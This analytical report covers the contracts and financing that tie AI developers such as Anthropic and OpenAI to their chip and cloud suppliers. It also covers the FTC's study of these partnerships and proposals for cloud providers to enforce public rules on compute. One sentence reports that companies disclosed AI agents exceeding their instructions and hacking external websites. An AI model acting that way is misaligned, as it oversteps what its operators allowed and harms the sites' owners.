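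The conditions on the $5 billion of financing give Amazon more influence over Anthropic's purchases than the shares do. If Anthropic takes less capacity from Amazon than planned, it may miss a milestone and lose access to that financing, and it would still owe the minimum payment. For a developer in this position, the price of switching provider includes the value of the lost financing.

A supplier also gains less from treating a customer badly if it owns shares in that customer. Fortune (2026) put Google's stake in Anthropic at about 14% in June. Suppose Google could delay a delivery to Anthropic and use the chips for its own Gemini models, and the delay would reduce Anthropic's value by $100 million. Google would bear about $14 million of that loss. The stake would discourage the delay only if Gemini's gain, minus any lost rent and damages owed, was less than that amount.

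The same stake could encourage Google to refuse capacity to another developer. If the refusal made Anthropic worth $100 million more, Google's stake would gain $14 million, and Google would profit if it lost less than that on the contract it turned down. In a shortage, Google might lose almost nothing, because it could rent the chips to someone else.

Broadcom has influence as a lender. Anthropic can use Broadcom's notes, worth up to $42 billion, only to pay rent on the chips it leases from Broadcom. Interest is 9% a year, or 13% during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", and is added to the debt every quarter. After five years, $1 billion of notes would grow to $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one. Anthropic can therefore postpone its rent, but doing so makes it dependent on Broadcom for longer.

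SpaceX competes with its customers and does not finance them. Renting chips to the makers of rival models makes sense for SpaceX as long as the rent is worth more than its own laboratory's use of the chips, and the 90-day exit lets it end the rental if that changes. A supplier that competes with Anthropic could offer it security only by giving up that exit.

### The FTC's study and what followed

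The FTC studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. In January 2024 it ordered the five companies to provide information, and it published its staff's report a year later.

The report describes "circular spending", in which a developer has to spend much of a cloud company's investment on that company's services. One cloud company listed the large spending commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. In 2023, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years. The pattern is much weaker now. Amazon's purchase and promised financing in 2026 total $20 billion, or 18% of Anthropic's $110.0 billion minimum spending commitment. The figure for Google is about 25%. Anthropic therefore has to get most of the money for the newer commitments from its customers and other investors.

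The staff also found that suppliers learned a lot about their partners. One supplier had access to its partner's customer counts and weekly revenue trends. One document described a partnership as a "crystal ball" for seeing what AI infrastructure would need in the future. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's output. Some of this access came from investment terms that an ordinary compute customer wouldn't have to accept. Anthropic still warns investors that its suppliers may learn things about its business that help them compete with it.

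The study is limited because the staff questioned only the five companies, removed much of the detail from the public version and didn't assess whether anyone had broken the law. They found that some partners got much bigger discounts than those on the public price lists, but couldn't say whether other large private customers got similar discounts.

Lina Khan, then FTC chair, said in an FTC press release that the partnerships could "create lock-in" and "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs". Ferguson (2025) agreed with only part of the report in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined. Ferguson replaced Khan as chair three days later.

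The FTC is now investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies for a different reason, the dangers that AI may pose to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). The companies had recently disclosed cases in which their AI agents exceeded their instructions and hacked external websites. In *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026), Capelouto and Gold expected the agency to demand information within weeks. Neither report connects the investigation with cloud contracts.

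### How OpenAI moved away from exclusivity

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft originally restricted where it could get compute. Microsoft gave up that power in stages.

| Period | What Microsoft had | What OpenAI could do |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to January 2025 | The position of exclusive cloud provider, which both companies reaffirmed in 2023 | Use another supplier only with Microsoft's agreement |
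| January to October 2025 | A right of first refusal on new capacity | Use another supplier if Microsoft declined to provide the capacity |
| Since October 2025 | A commitment to buy $250 billion of Azure services | Use any supplier, while still owing Microsoft its purchases |

Exclusivity took a lot of work to begin as well as to end. OpenAI had to move its existing services to Azure, and the FTC's staff found a change to OpenAI's public code labelled "move to azure" from December 2020, 17 months after the partnership began. A single change to old code is weak evidence of how long the main work took, but it suggests the move wasn't quick.

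A right of first refusal can discourage other suppliers even though it allows them to bid. Suppose a rival spends $5 million designing a cluster for OpenAI. If the deal looks profitable, Microsoft takes it and the rival has wasted its money. If Microsoft declines, the rival may worry that Microsoft knows of a problem with the deal. OpenAI still signed large contracts with CoreWeave and Oracle while Microsoft held this right, so Microsoft evidently didn't want to supply all the capacity that OpenAI needed.

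The change in October 2025 gave OpenAI more choice over its next supplier, because Microsoft could no longer block a deal with a competitor. It also made Microsoft's revenue more certain, because OpenAI committed to spend $250 billion with it. How much freedom OpenAI gained depends on its growth and on the cancellation terms, which are private. If OpenAI grows quickly, it can meet the commitment and still have plenty of work to place elsewhere. If it doesn't, the commitment could tie it to Microsoft almost as effectively as exclusivity did.

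### Could cloud companies enforce public rules?

A company that can switch off a developer's chips could also use that power on a government's behalf, as Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). Under their proposal, cloud companies would secure AI systems against theft, keep records of their largest customers, check what those customers do and act against any that break the rules. They could respond by refusing one large training job or, at most, by suspending the customer's account.

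Heim and colleagues argued that a provider could do much of this without reading a customer's data. It can use information that it mostly has already to help determine whether a job is training a model or serving one, and how much computing the job has used. Their case study was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

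Ownership limits how far a system that depends on outside suppliers could work. Epoch AI estimates that five leading developers used 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which the AI laboratories of Google, Meta and SpaceX used about 3.2 million. These three companies own most of what they use, so such a system would have missed about half the total, and a government would have to regulate them directly. Leasing adds a further complication. The vehicle that owns Anthropic's Google-designed chips has no data centre, so the operator, Fluidstack, would have to cut off the chips.

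Contract terms determine what a provider risks by cutting off a customer. Amazon's standard agreement allows suspension for reasons such as a security risk, but a negotiated contract may be narrower, and a provider that suspended a customer without the right to do so could owe large damages. A law requiring the suspension could protect the provider. If the contract is terminable, the provider can more simply give notice, without showing that the customer broke any rule, though 90 days' notice is a long time if a model is already dangerous.

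The provider must also be willing to suspend a developer. Amazon might hesitate, because it would be suspending a customer that it partly owns and that has promised it $110.0 billion. Google or SpaceX could have the opposite motive, since a suspension would disable a competitor. A regulator or court would therefore be a better judge of whether a developer had broken the rules, and the provider would only carry out the order.

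A developer that uses several clouds is harder to monitor. If it does 6 × 10²⁵ operations of a training run with one provider and the same amount with another, the total exceeds the limit of 10²⁶, but neither provider sees a run above it. Providers would have to report smaller runs, under a shared customer identifier, so that a regulator could add them up.

Using several clouds also weakens the effect of a suspension. Suppose a developer rents equal amounts of capacity from three providers, can run its software on all of them, and uses 30% of the total to serve customers and 70% for research. If one provider suspends the developer, it can move the affected customers to the other two and cut research by nearly half, and the public might not notice. Anthropic already sells Claude through all three of the largest clouds, so stopping Claude altogether would take an order to every provider at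 once. Such an order would also cut off the businesses that depend on Claude, which is a reason to begin with something narrower, such as a ban on new training runs.

### Who decides what

The table shows who usually makes each decision under each arrangement, though a contract can give any of these decisions to the other side. In a backstop, the guarantor is a company like Nvidia, which has promised to buy the capacity CoreWeave can't sell.

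| Decision | Outright ownership | Firm contract | Terminable contract | Backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What runs on the chips | Owner | Buyer, within the permitted uses | Buyer, until either side leaves | Whichever customer has the capacity; the guarantor only if nobody else takes it |
| Who else may use them | Owner | Supplier, unless the contract allows subletting | Supplier, unless the contract allows subletting | Supplier |
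| When the arrangement ends | Owner, by selling or retiring the chips | Neither side alone before the term ends, except after a serious breach | Either side, by giving notice | Neither side alone, though the supplier can sell the capacity to others |
| What happens when the contract is silent | No contract is needed | Supplier, if it owns and operates the chips | Supplier, but the buyer can threaten to leave | Supplier |
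| When to install newer chips | Owner | Supplier, usually after the term ends | Supplier, after giving notice | Supplier |
| Who pays if demand collapses | Owner | Buyer, up to its minimum | Buyer during the notice period, then the supplier | Guarantor, up to its limit |
| Who can cut off a user that breaks public rules | Owner, or the state acting against it | Supplier, if the contract or the law allows it | Supplier, at once if the contract or the law allows it, otherwise by giving notice | Supplier, under its contract with the user |
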